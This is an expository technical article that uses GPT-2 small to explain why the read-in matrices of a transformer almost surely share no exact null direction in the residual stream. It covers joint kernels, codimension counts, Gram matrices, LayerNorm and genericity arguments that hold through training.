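# Why the Read-In Matrices of a Transformer Share No Exact Null Direction

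## What later layers read from the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, and a series of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token.

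Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and its width $d$ stays the same. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, credit Elhage and colleagues with popularizing this view and trace it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020.

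On this view, a layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to the stream by multiplying its own result by another weight matrix and adding the product back. All the nonlinear work happens between the read and the write. So if the reading matrix maps some direction of the stream to zero, the layer's response cannot depend on the stream's component in that direction. If every later reading matrix maps the direction to zero, that component cannot affect the rest of the network's computation. Whether a trained transformer has such a direction depends mostly on its weights, which can be examined without running any text through the model.

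### The block and its read-in matrices

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the running example here because it is small and well studied. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it in four sizes. The smallest, usually called GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and a stream of width $d = 768$. Its predecessor applied layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a step that recentres and rescales a vector, elsewhere in the block; Radford and colleagues moved it to the input of each sublayer and put one more after the last block. This is the pre-norm arrangement, and one layer of it computes

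$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x')).$$

LayerNorm acts only on the copy that the sublayer reads. The stream itself goes on to the next sum unnormalised.

The attention sublayer consists of heads that work in parallel: 12 of them in GPT-2 small, according to the default configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, which gives each head 64 dimensions. A head multiplies the normalised stream at every position by three matrices. The products with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the queries and keys, whose dot products determine how much each position attends to each earlier one, and the product with $W_V$ is the value, the content that moves. The MLP has one input matrix, $W_I$, with a row for each neuron. Its 3,072 neurons are four times the width of the stream, the ratio that Elhage and colleagues describe as typical. (Many newer models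 give the MLP a second input matrix, the gate, which reads the stream in the same way.) Together with the unembedding $W_U$, these are the read-in matrices, the ones that multiply the normalised stream directly:

| Read-in matrix | Shape in GPT-2 small | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Query, $W_Q$ | 64 × 768 per head; 768 × 768 for all 12 heads | every layer |
| Key, $W_K$ | 64 × 768 per head; 768 × 768 for all 12 heads | every layer |
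| Value, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 per head; 768 × 768 for all 12 heads | every layer |
| MLP input, $W_I$ | 3,072 × 768 | every layer |
| Unembedding, $W_U$ | 50,257 × 768 | once, after layer 12 |

A layer's two output matrices are not on the list because they don't read from the stream directly. One multiplies the results of the heads and the other multiplies the activations of the neurons, both of which are computed from what other matrices have already read.

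In the table, the stream is a column vector, so every read-in matrix has 768 columns and multiplies the stream from the left. Dar and colleagues write the stream as rows and put the attention matrices on the right, which transposes them. In that notation, the same directions are in each matrix's left null space.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each row of its $W_U$ is also a token's embedding. The unembedding therefore maps a direction to zero only if that direction is perpendicular to all 50,257 token embeddings. Pythia, a family of 16 research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, uses separate matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023).

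### Kernels and stacked matrices

The kernel of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ with $Wv = 0$. It always contains the zero vector, and it is called trivial if it contains no other. The rank of $W$ is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank plus the dimension of the kernel equals the number of columns of $W$.

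A single attention head leaves most of the residual stream unread. In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix has 64 rows, so its rank is at most 64 and its kernel has at least $768 - 64 = 704$ dimensions. The same is true of its key and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads working on such small subspaces can easily write to completely separate parts of the stream and never interact. It is therefore ordinary for one head to be unable to read a direction, but it would be remarkable if every later head, every later MLP and the unembedding were all unable to read the same one.

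A site is a point in the network at which one examines the residual stream, such as "after layer 5". The joint kernel at a site is the intersection of the kernels of all read-in matrices downstream of it. Placing those matrices one above another gives the stacked matrix, which still has $d$ columns. Its kernel is the joint kernel, because it maps a vector $v$ to zero exactly when every block does.

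Three columns are enough to see this at work. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel of $A$ is the plane of vectors $(x, y, z)$ with $x + y = 0$, and that of $B$ is the plane with $y + z = 0$. The stacked matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

imposes both conditions, and the vectors that meet both are the multiples of $(1, -1, 1)$, the line in which the two planes cross. Stack a third row $(1, 0, 0)$ below these and the line shrinks to the zero vector, since now $x = 0$ as well. The row $(1, 0, -1)$ would have had no such effect. It is $A$ minus $B$, and $(1, -1, 1)$ already satisfies the condition it imposes.

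The vector $(1, -1, 1)$ lies along none of the three coordinate axes, and the two stacked rows have no zero in the same column. In a full-size model, too, a null direction need not lie along a coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream can be rotated, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A search for columns of zeros would therefore miss nearly every way in which a null direction could occur.

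### Why a vector in the joint kernel changes nothing

A direction is exactly ignorable if changing the stream along it by any amount, on any input, leaves the output logits unchanged. Vectors in the joint kernel have this property, but this needs an argument, because later layers read the stream after other layers have written to it.

For now we ignore normalisation. Let $v$ lie in the joint kernel at the site after layer $\ell$. We run the model twice on the same text, and in the second run we add $c_i v$ to the stream at this site at each position $i$, where the numbers $c_i$ can be arbitrarily large and can differ between positions. We claim that from this site to the end, the streams of the two runs differ at position $i$ by exactly $c_i v$.

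At the site itself this is true by construction. Suppose it is still true when the stream arrives at some later sublayer, and suppose first that this is an attention sublayer. For each head,

$$W_Q(x_i + c_i v) = W_Q x_i + c_i W_Q v = W_Q x_i,$$

and the same calculation works for $W_K$ and $W_V$. All queries, keys and values agree between the runs, at every position. So the attention weights agree, and so does the vector $a_i$ that the sublayer writes. The streams leave the sublayer as $x_i + a_i$ and $x_i + a_i + c_i v$, which still differ by $c_i v$. If the sublayer is an MLP, put $W_I$ in place of the three attention matrices: every neuron receives the same input in both runs, and what happens after that, however nonlinear, is the same too.

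By induction, the difference passes unchanged through all the remaining sublayers. The unembedding then gives $W_U(x_i + c_i v) = W_U x_i$, so the two runs have identical logits.

The derivation leaves out bias vectors and position encoding, but neither affects the result. GPT-2 adds a bias vector after multiplying by each query, key, value and MLP input matrix, and this vector is the same in both runs. Pythia encodes a token's position by rotating its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position, but it does this after multiplying by $W_Q$ or $W_K$, which has already removed $v$.

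A matrix can read a direction without affecting the logits. For example, if a head's output matrix were zero, nothing its value matrix read would reach the logits through that head. A joint kernel that contains only the zero vector therefore shows that the weights read every nonzero direction, but not that the network uses what it reads.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, argues that the stream is better described as additive than linear. If one adds a vector to the stream at some layer, the stream at a later layer is in general not the old one plus that vector, because the MLPs and the normalisation respond nonlinearly and every later contribution changes. Additivity alone therefore guarantees very little about the effect of an intervention. That seems right, but vectors in the joint kernel would be an exception. If normalisation is set aside,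 adding such a vector $v$ would change the later stream by exactly $v$. The note also considers the idea that an MLP is unaffected by whatever lies outside the span of its weights, and dismisses it as vacuous for a matrix of rank $d$, since no part of the stream then lies outside that span.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a kind of memory in which information persists until a layer removes it. They report hints of neurons and heads that do so by reading a direction and writing back its negative. No layer could remove a vector in the joint kernel this way, because no layer could read it. A layer might still write along the same direction for some other reason, but it would write the same amount whether or not the vector was there.

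Normalisation complicates the proof because LayerNorm rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, including $v$. A later section deals with this. Elhage and colleagues show that LayerNorm's other operations are fixed and can be absorbed into the adjacent weights, so they don't affect the proof. Transformers without normalisation also exist in practice. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models up to XL, the largest, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

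### How the joint kernel depends on the site

Each layer that the stream has passed takes its matrices off the list. After layer 11 of GPT-2 small, the stacked matrix holds the read-in matrices of layer 12 (5,376 rows) and the unembedding (50,257 rows). After layer 12 it is the unembedding alone. Taking rows away removes conditions and adds none, so the joint kernel can only grow or stay as it is. With $K_\ell$ for the joint kernel after layer $\ell$, and $K_0$ for the one before the first layer,

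$$K_0 \subseteq K_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq K_{12} = \ker W_U.$$

For instance, a direction that only layer 6 reads would matter after layer 5 but be exactly ignorable after layer 6. The chain also implies that if the unembedding alone has a trivial kernel, so does the stacked matrix at every earlier site, whatever the attention and MLP weights are.

The order of reads within a layer makes a smaller difference. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention and reads a stream to which attention has already written, so there is an additional site in the middle of each layer, where the layer's own $W_I$ is still downstream but its query, key and value matrices are not. Pythia runs the two sublayers side by side. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give the formula for this design, which Pythia shares according to Penzai's *gpt_neox* documentation:

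$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)),$$

where FF is the MLP. Black and colleagues chose it mainly for speed; an earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput that way. They had meant both sublayers to share one LayerNorm, and the second one is there because of an oversight in their code.

This changes little for the joint kernel. The types of read-in matrix stay the same, and Pythia's 160-million-parameter model matches GPT-2 small in depth, width and number of heads. However, the site in the middle of the layer disappears, and the proof handles attention and the MLP in a single step because both read the same stream. Layer 7 is the first to read what attention writes in layer 6 of a Pythia model, whereas in GPT-2 small the 3,072 MLP neurons of layer 6 would already have read it.

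### Whether such a direction exists

Observations by Elhage and colleagues count both for and against the joint kernel containing a nonzero vector. They expect space in the stream to be in very high demand. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the later layers contain as many again, and everything the earlier layers communicate to the later ones has to pass through the stream. It would be odd for a trained network to leave a dimension unused under those conditions. However, when they ran a principal component analysis on the embeddings and unembeddings of their wider models, most of the variation was concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. The unembedding therefore responds only faintly to many directions, and it is the only matrix that reads the stream after the last layer.

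A direction that later layers read only faintly is still outside their joint kernel, so there are two questions to ask about a trained model. The first is whether any joint kernel contains a nonzero vector. Probably none does, because the stacked matrix has far more rows than columns. The second is how close any direction comes to being in the kernel. The smallest singular value of the stacked matrix measures this. It is the shortest output the matrix can produce from a vector of length one, and it is zero exactly when the joint kernel contains a nonzero vector.

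## Why the kernels of many read-in matrices share no direction

A matrix with more rows than columns can still have a large kernel. If all 114,769 rows of GPT-2 small's stacked matrix were copies of a single row, the kernel would have 767 dimensions. To argue that the kernels of the read-in matrices share no direction, one has to count the conditions the matrices impose and also assume that enough of them are linearly independent.

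### Counting conditions

In the earlier three-column example, each row that added a new condition reduced the kernel by one dimension, from the whole space to a plane, then to a line, and finally to the origin, which a fourth row could not reduce further.

Two kinds of coincidence can prevent this. The second plane may be the same as the first, as with the rows $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 0)$. Or the third plane may contain the line where the first two meet, as happened with the row $(1, 0, -1)$. In both cases, the new row is a weighted sum of the rows above it, so it adds no new condition.

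The same reasoning works in $d$ dimensions. A matrix of rank $r$ imposes $r$ independent linear conditions, so its kernel has $d - r$ dimensions. Now stack several matrices $W_1, \dots, W_m$ with ranks $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The rank of the stack cannot exceed the sum of the ranks, and it cannot exceed $d$. The matrices are in general position if the rank of the stack, and of every smaller stack of some of them, is as large as these two limits allow. In that case

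$$\dim(\ker W_1 \cap \dots \cap \ker W_m) = \max\Bigl(0,\; d - \sum_i r_i\Bigr).$$

Without general position, the ranks give only a range:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; d - \sum_i r_i\Bigr) \;\le\; \dim(\ker W_1 \cap \dots \cap \ker W_m) \;\le\; d - \max_i r_i.$$

The lower limit holds because the stack's rank is at most the sum of the matrices' ranks. The upper limit holds because the intersection lies inside the smallest kernel. For three planes through the origin in three dimensions, the dimension of the intersection ranges from 0, when the planes meet only at the origin, to 2, when they coincide.

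### The count for GPT-2 small

One head's query matrix has 64 rows and leaves a kernel of 704 dimensions. The head's key and value matrices add 128 rows, so the three together leave $768 - 192 = 576$ dimensions. Two heads leave 384, three leave 192, and four of the layer's twelve heads leave none, since $4 \times 192 = 768$.

Even kernels this large can have no direction in common if there are enough of them. The kernel of one query matrix has 704 dimensions, more than nine tenths of the space, and any two such kernels share at least 640. Each further query matrix can remove another 64. In general position, the kernels of eleven matrices share 64 dimensions and the kernels of all twelve share none, because the twelve matrices together have 768 rows, exactly as many as the space has dimensions.

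These figures assume that each head's matrices have rank 64 and that their rows do not repeat one another's conditions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) studies the subspaces that these rows span in GPT-2 small, and also assumes that each has the full 64 dimensions. It scores the overlap of two subspaces by summing the squared cosines of their 64 principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones.

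Between two matrices, only a principal angle of exactly zero costs the stack any rank. Two 64-dimensional subspaces placed at random in 768 dimensions have an average score of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, yet they share no direction at all. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found two heads whose output subspaces overlap strongly with the key subspaces of many later heads, which suggests that those later heads read from partly the same region of the stream. That is compatible with general position, which rules out exact repetition and nothing weaker. (With three or more matrices it isn't enough to compare them in pairs, because a row of one can be a weighted sum of rows from two others.)

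The twelve heads of a layer have $12 \times 192 = 2{,}304$ rows in total. According to *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), GPT-2 implementations often store these rows as one fused matrix and split its output into queries, keys and values. One can then examine this part of the stack without assembling it. The MLP input matrix adds 3,072 rows, so each layer has 5,376, seven times the width of the stream. Twelve layers have 64,512 rows. The unembedding adds 50,257, so the whole stack has 114,769 rows and 768 columns, or about 149 rows per column.

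The stack never comes close to running out of rows. After layer 6 it still has 82,513, and the unembedding alone has 65 times as many as it needs. (An architecture that left fewer than $d$ rows downstream of some site would have a nonzero joint kernel there whatever its weights.)

### How many equations a shared direction must satisfy

The intersection formula implies that a generic stack has a trivial kernel. To measure how special the exceptions are, we also need their codimension. The codimension of a set is the dimension of the containing space minus the dimension of the set. In three-dimensional space, a surface has codimension 1, a curve 2 and a point 3. The codimension is roughly the number of independent equations that a point must satisfy to belong to the set.

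Here the points are matrices. An $N \times d$ matrix has $Nd$ entries, so the matrices of this shape form a space of $Nd$ dimensions. Those whose kernel has exactly $k$ dimensions form a set of codimension

$$k(N - d + k).$$

To derive this, let $r = d - k$ be the rank. A matrix of rank $r$ contains an invertible block of $r$ rows and $r$ columns. Reorder the rows and columns so that this block, $A$, is at the top left:

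$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiply the top rows by $CA^{-1}$ and subtract the result from the bottom rows. This doesn't change the rank, and it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & R \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = D - CA^{-1}B.$$

The top rows contribute rank $r$ and the bottom rows contribute the rank of $R$, so a nearby matrix has rank $r$ exactly when $R = 0$. Since $R$ has $N - r$ rows and $d - r$ columns, the condition $R = 0$ gives $(N - r)(d - r)$ equations. They are independent because each one fixes a different entry of $D$ once $A$, $B$ and $C$ are chosen. Substituting $r = d - k$ gives the formula.

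The block $R$ is a Schur complement. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) also uses it as a coordinate that measures how far a matrix's rank exceeds $r$. For square matrices, the formula reduces to $k^2$, the codimension in *Generic steady state bifurcations in monoid equivariant dynamics* (2018). For rectangular matrices, *Singularity of Data Analytic Operations* (2013) shows that the $n \times q$ matrices of rank $k$ form a smooth set of dimension $nk + kq - k^2$. Subtracting this from $nq$ gives the codimension, $(n - k)(q - k)$, which matches the formula, except that $k$ now denotes the rank.

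The case $k = 1$ can be counted more directly. The kernel contains a given vector $v$ when each of the $N$ rows is perpendicular to $v$, which imposes $N$ equations. Since $v$ can point in any direction, and a direction in $d$ dimensions has $d - 1$ free parameters, the net number of conditions is $N - (d - 1) = N - d + 1$.

The table shows the formula's results for parts of GPT-2 small. The last column gives the codimension of the set of matrices whose kernel is one dimension larger than in general position.

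| Matrices in the stack | Rows | Kernel dimension in general position | Codimension of one dimension more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's query matrix | 64 | 704 | 705 |
| One head's query, key and value | 192 | 576 | 577 |
| Query, key and value of four heads | 768 | 0 | 1 |
| Query, key and value of all 12 heads | 2,304 | 0 | 1,537 |
| One MLP input matrix | 3,072 | 0 | 2,305 |
| One whole layer | 5,376 | 0 | 4,609 |
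| Unembedding | 50,257 | 0 | 49,490 |
| All layers and the unembedding | 114,769 | 0 | 114,002 |

The square stack of four heads acquires a kernel most easily, because only one equation must hold: its determinant must be zero. Every row beyond the 768th adds one more equation, so the weights of the whole stack would have to satisfy 114,002 equations at once to share a kernel. A two-dimensional shared kernel would require 228,006. The formula also supports the assumption that a head's query matrix has its full rank of 64, since a rank of 63 would already require 705 equations to hold.

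In GPT-2 small, the entries of the stack can vary independently. The tied embedding isn't a read-in matrix, so no weight occurs twice in the stack. If a model used the same weights in every layer, the repeated rows would add no new constraints and would count only once.

Sets of codimension 1 and codimension 114,002 both have zero volume, so a matrix drawn from any ordinary continuous distribution belongs to either with probability zero. The higher codimension makes it much rarer for a matrix to come close to the set. In a bounded region of three-dimensional space, the points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a surface take up a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the points that close to a curve take up a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In general, the volume around a set of codimension $c$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^c$. For random weights,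 then, even a stack that comes close to having a shared null direction is extraordinarily rare. Trained weights aren't a random draw, and whether they can still be treated as being in general position is a separate question.

### The same statement with Gram matrices

One can also describe the joint kernel without the tall matrix. The Gram matrix of $W$ is $W^\top W$, which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns however many rows $W$ has. For any vector $v$,

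$$v^\top W^\top W v = \lVert Wv \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A symmetric matrix for which this product is never negative is called positive semidefinite. Add up the Gram matrices of all the read-in matrices downstream of a site and call the sum $S$. Then

$$v^\top S v = \sum_i \lVert W_i v \rVert^2.$$

If $Sv = 0$, the left side is zero. The terms on the right are squares and cannot cancel, so every one of them is zero too and $W_i v = 0$ for all $i$. Conversely, if every $W_i$ maps $v$ to zero, so does $S$. Hence

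$$\ker \sum_i W_i^\top W_i = \bigcap_i \ker W_i.$$

With the rows $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ of the earlier example, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and it maps $(1, -1, 1)$ to zero as expected. The third row, $(1, 0, 0)$, adds 1 to the top left entry. The determinant rises from 0 to 1, and the kernel is trivial.

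Adding the read-in matrices themselves would not identify the null directions they share, even if they had the same shape. If $W_2 = -W_1$, the sum $W_1 + W_2$ maps every vector to zero, although each matrix alone may map only the zero vector to zero.

The sum of the Gram matrices is also the Gram matrix of the whole stack, so it can be built one read-in matrix at a time. For GPT-2 small it has 589,824 entries, while the stack has 88 million. Multiplying any term by a positive number changes the sum but not its kernel, so it doesn't matter that some read-in matrices have much larger weights than others. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, use sums of this kind to measure how strongly a layer reads a coordinate. They add the Gram matrices of all heads for each type of attention matrix, and those of the gate and input matrices for the MLP.

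The kernels of a head's query and key matrices do not depend on an arbitrary choice in how the head's weights are written. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) shows that multiplying a head's query matrix and bias by any invertible matrix $A$, and its key matrix and bias by the inverse transpose of $A$, leaves every attention score unchanged. The kernels stay the same because $AW_Q v$ is zero exactly when $W_Q v$ is. The Gram matrices and singular values generally change, so how faintly a query matrix reads a direction outside its kernel depends partly on this choice.

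### When every matrix avoids the same direction

In three dimensions, take a thousand rows of the form $(a_i, b_i, 0)$, no two of them proportional. Each row has rank 1, so the intersection formula gives $\max(0, 3 - 1000) = 0$ for the dimension of the shared kernel. But every row maps $(0, 0, 1)$ to zero, so the kernels are different planes that share a line, like the pages of an open book meeting at the spine. The stack has rank 2, and adding more rows of this form would not raise it.

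One can do the same to a transformer. Choose a unit vector $u$ and replace every read-in matrix $W$ by

$$W(I - uu^\top),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets removes the component along $u$ before $W$ acts, so $u$ now lies in every kernel. The ranks hardly change. A head's query matrix still has rank 64 unless $u$ happens to lie in the span of its rows, because its kernel already had 704 dimensions and needed only to turn a little to take in $u$. The MLP input matrices and the unembedding go from rank 768 to 767. In GPT-2 small, with its 432 attention matrices, 12 MLP input matrices and one unembedding, the sum of the ranks would fall from 37,632 to 37,619. The formula gives zero before and after, and after the change it is wrong.

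LayerNorm's mean subtraction has this form. Rosario Freytes states that, as a result, adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream leaves LayerNorm's output exactly unchanged. So each matrix that reads through a LayerNorm receives nothing along the mean direction of the stream, and adding layers doesn't change this.

The count therefore gives an upper bound on the dimension of the joint kernel only if the matrices are in general position. Based on rank alone, the joint kernel of GPT-2 small's 432 attention matrices could have any dimension from 0 to 704, because each matrix has rank 64 and they could all have the same kernel.

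Trained matrices do sometimes agree about what to read weakly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained three models of the Llama design and one of the Qwen3 design, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. They looked at massive activations, a handful of coordinates of the stream (5 to 10 in each model) whose values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Each read-in matrix got a score for each coordinate $k$,

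$$\frac{1}{1 + d\,G_{kk}/\operatorname{tr}(G)},$$

where $G$ is its Gram matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(G)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$. The score is 0.5 if the matrix reads the coordinate with average strength and 1 if it doesn't read it at all. In the query, value and MLP matrices of all four models, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate. The key matrices showed the effect only faintly on this score.

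The matrices are not independent of one another, since they read the same few coordinates weakly, but their weights on those coordinates are far from zero. For the query, value and MLP matrices, the median scores of the massive coordinates were between 0.59 and 0.78, even though each coordinate's score came from the layer that reads it most weakly. A score of 0.78 means that the matrix still reads the coordinate with 28% of the average squared weight. These scores therefore give no evidence that the coordinates lie in the joint kernel.

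In one variant of their 1.28-billion-parameter model, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues constrained each layer's value matrix to stay orthogonal during training. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its kernel is trivial. The query and MLP matrices still read the massive coordinates weakly, and the model predicted text almost as well as before, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 14.24 instead of 14.21. Yet one such value matrix downstream of a site makes the joint kernel there trivial, even if all the other matrices share a null direction.

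The joint kernel has dimension at most $d - \max_i r_i$, whether or not the matrices are in general position, so it is trivial if any one read-in matrix has rank $d$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plots the 100 smallest singular values of the MLP input matrix in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and concludes that all 12 matrices have full rank. So, as far as a numerical calculation can establish an exact rank, the joint kernel is trivial at every site that still has an MLP ahead of it. This result applies to the normalised stream that $W_I$ multiplies, so the mean direction remains an exception. After layer 12, only the unembedding remains, so it must supply all 768 conditions for the joint kernel to be trivial.

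## What "generic" means and whether training preserves it

The intersection formula applies to matrices in general position, and trained matrices are not random draws. The usual defence is that full rank is generic: it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, meaning a set that one can cover with boxes of arbitrarily small total volume. For a trained model, this defence needs three premises:

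1. The stacks with a nonzero kernel form a set of measure zero.
2. Random initialisation puts the model outside that set with probability one.
3. Finitely many training steps do not move it into the set, again with probability one.

It is enough to argue this for the unembedding, since a trivial kernel there makes every joint kernel trivial.

### Rank deficiency as a polynomial equation

Let $M$ have $N$ rows and $d$ columns, with $N \ge d$. The Gram matrix $M^\top M$ has the same kernel as $M$, so $M$ has a nonzero kernel exactly when

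$$\det(M^\top M) = 0.$$

The left side is a polynomial in the entries of $M$. For GPT-2 small's unembedding, it has degree 1,536 in 38.6 million variables. We only need to show that it isn't zero everywhere. If the first $d$ rows of $M$ form the identity matrix and the rest are zero, the determinant is 1.

A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere vanishes only on a set of measure zero. In one variable, this holds because the polynomial has finitely many roots. A polynomial in several variables can be written as a polynomial in the last variable whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. At least one coefficient is not identically zero, and by induction it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. For all other values of those variables, the polynomial has finitely many roots in the last variable. Almost every line parallel to the last axis therefore meets the zero set in finitely many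 points, so the zero set has measure zero.

Tied weights could invalidate this argument. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix, $ad - bc$, is not identically zero, but it becomes so if all four entries must be equal. We therefore need to check that some setting of the model's actual parameters still gives full rank. GPT-2 has such a setting because the entries of its tied matrix can vary independently, so the identity-and-zeros example still works.

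The argument also holds after folding in LayerNorm's gains, which multiplies the determinant by the product of the squared gains. That product is zero only if some gain is zero. But folding in the mean subtraction puts the mean direction in the kernel for any weights, so the polynomial is zero everywhere and the argument fails for the full space. It still works on the $d - 1$ dimensions perpendicular to the mean direction.

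A change to the stream that raises all logits by the same amount leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. To rule this out, the differences between the tokens' unembedding vectors must span the whole space, which is slightly stronger than requiring the vectors themselves to span it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one half of the "diversity condition", which earlier theorems assumed to show that two models with the same output probabilities have linearly related representations. The other half is that the vectors the model computes from text also span the space. The polynomial argument shows that the unembedding half holds for almost all weights, since subtracting one token's row from the others still leaves 50,256 rows in GPT-2.

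### From initialisation through training

A probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, gives probability zero to every set of measure zero. A freshly initialised unembedding with independent Gaussian entries therefore has full rank with probability one. (A recipe that started the matrix at zero would be an exception.)

Training is harder to analyze because a single gradient step can map a whole region to a single point. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks with Piecewise Analytic Activations* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a one-parameter example in which the loss is $\theta^2$ outside the interval from $-2$ to $2$. There the gradient is $2\theta$, so a step of size $\eta$ takes $\theta$ to $(1 - 2\eta)\theta$. A step with $\eta = 0.25$ halves $\theta$, but one with $\eta = 0.5$ takes every starting point outside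 the interval to exactly zero.

To preserve full rank, each training step must be non-singular, meaning that the points it sends into any set of measure zero also form a set of measure zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published proof that transformer training has this property. It proves a theorem about prompts: with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token position after the last layer, both at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps.

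The part of the proof that bears on rank goes as follows. A gradient step is the map $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and the determinant of its Jacobian is

$$\det\bigl(I - \eta \nabla^2 L(\theta)\bigr).$$

If the loss is real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), so is this determinant. Like a polynomial, a real-analytic function on the whole space either is zero everywhere or vanishes only on a set of measure zero. One point where the determinant is nonzero is therefore enough. Nikolaou and colleagues choose the point where every parameter is zero. Let $w$ be the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the target distribution. They show that the Hessian there has eigenvalues $\lVert w \rVert$ and $-\lVert w \rVert$, each $d$ times, and otherwise zeros, so the determinant is

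$$\bigl(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\bigr)^d.$$

This is positive for every step size between 0 and 1, since $\lVert w \rVert < 1$ when the target is a single token. Outside the set where the determinant vanishes, the step is locally invertible, so it cannot flatten a region. The parameters therefore still have a density after one step and, by induction, after any finite number of steps.

This carries over to rank because the density argument doesn't depend on prompts. We only have to replace the set of parameters where two prompts collide with the set where $\det(W_U^\top W_U) = 0$. Nikolaou and colleagues use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but their calculation also works for GPT-2's tied matrix, because the only nonzero second derivatives at the all-zeros point come from the product of the unembedding and the final LayerNorm's bias, and tying doesn't change that product.

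We can infer little about rank from the injectivity theorem or the experiments that accompany it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. But deleting one direction from a 768-dimensional space would almost never make two of 100,000 points coincide, so a model with a null direction could pass the same test.

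The theorem covers full-batch, mini-batch and single-example gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with analytic activation functions. The last condition is mild, since all 18 language models in a survey by Nikolaou and colleagues meet it. ReLU is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. For piecewise analytic activations like ReLU, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that gradient steps are non-singular for almost all step sizes in networks of fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers. They leave residual networks and other optimisers open, though they expect the extension to residual networks to be routine.

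The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't fully cover actual training runs. It leaves out momentum, weight decay and Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models. It also requires the initial distribution to have a density over all parameters jointly. Practitioners usually draw the weight matrices at random but start LayerNorm's gains at exactly one and its biases at exactly zero, so the initial distribution has no density on the full parameter space.

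For rank alone, a shorter argument closes most of both gaps. Fix the order of the training data and the starting gains and biases. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weight matrices and $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_T$ the step sizes, and treat all of them as variables in

$$F(\theta_0, \eta_1, \dots, \eta_T) = \det\bigl(W_U(T)^\top W_U(T)\bigr),$$

where $W_U(T)$ is the unembedding after $T$ steps. If every update is analytic, so is $F$. When all step sizes are zero, the weights never move and $F$ is the determinant at initialisation, which is not identically zero. So $F$ vanishes only on a set of measure zero. It follows that for almost every choice of step sizes, almost every initialisation ends with an unembedding of full rank.

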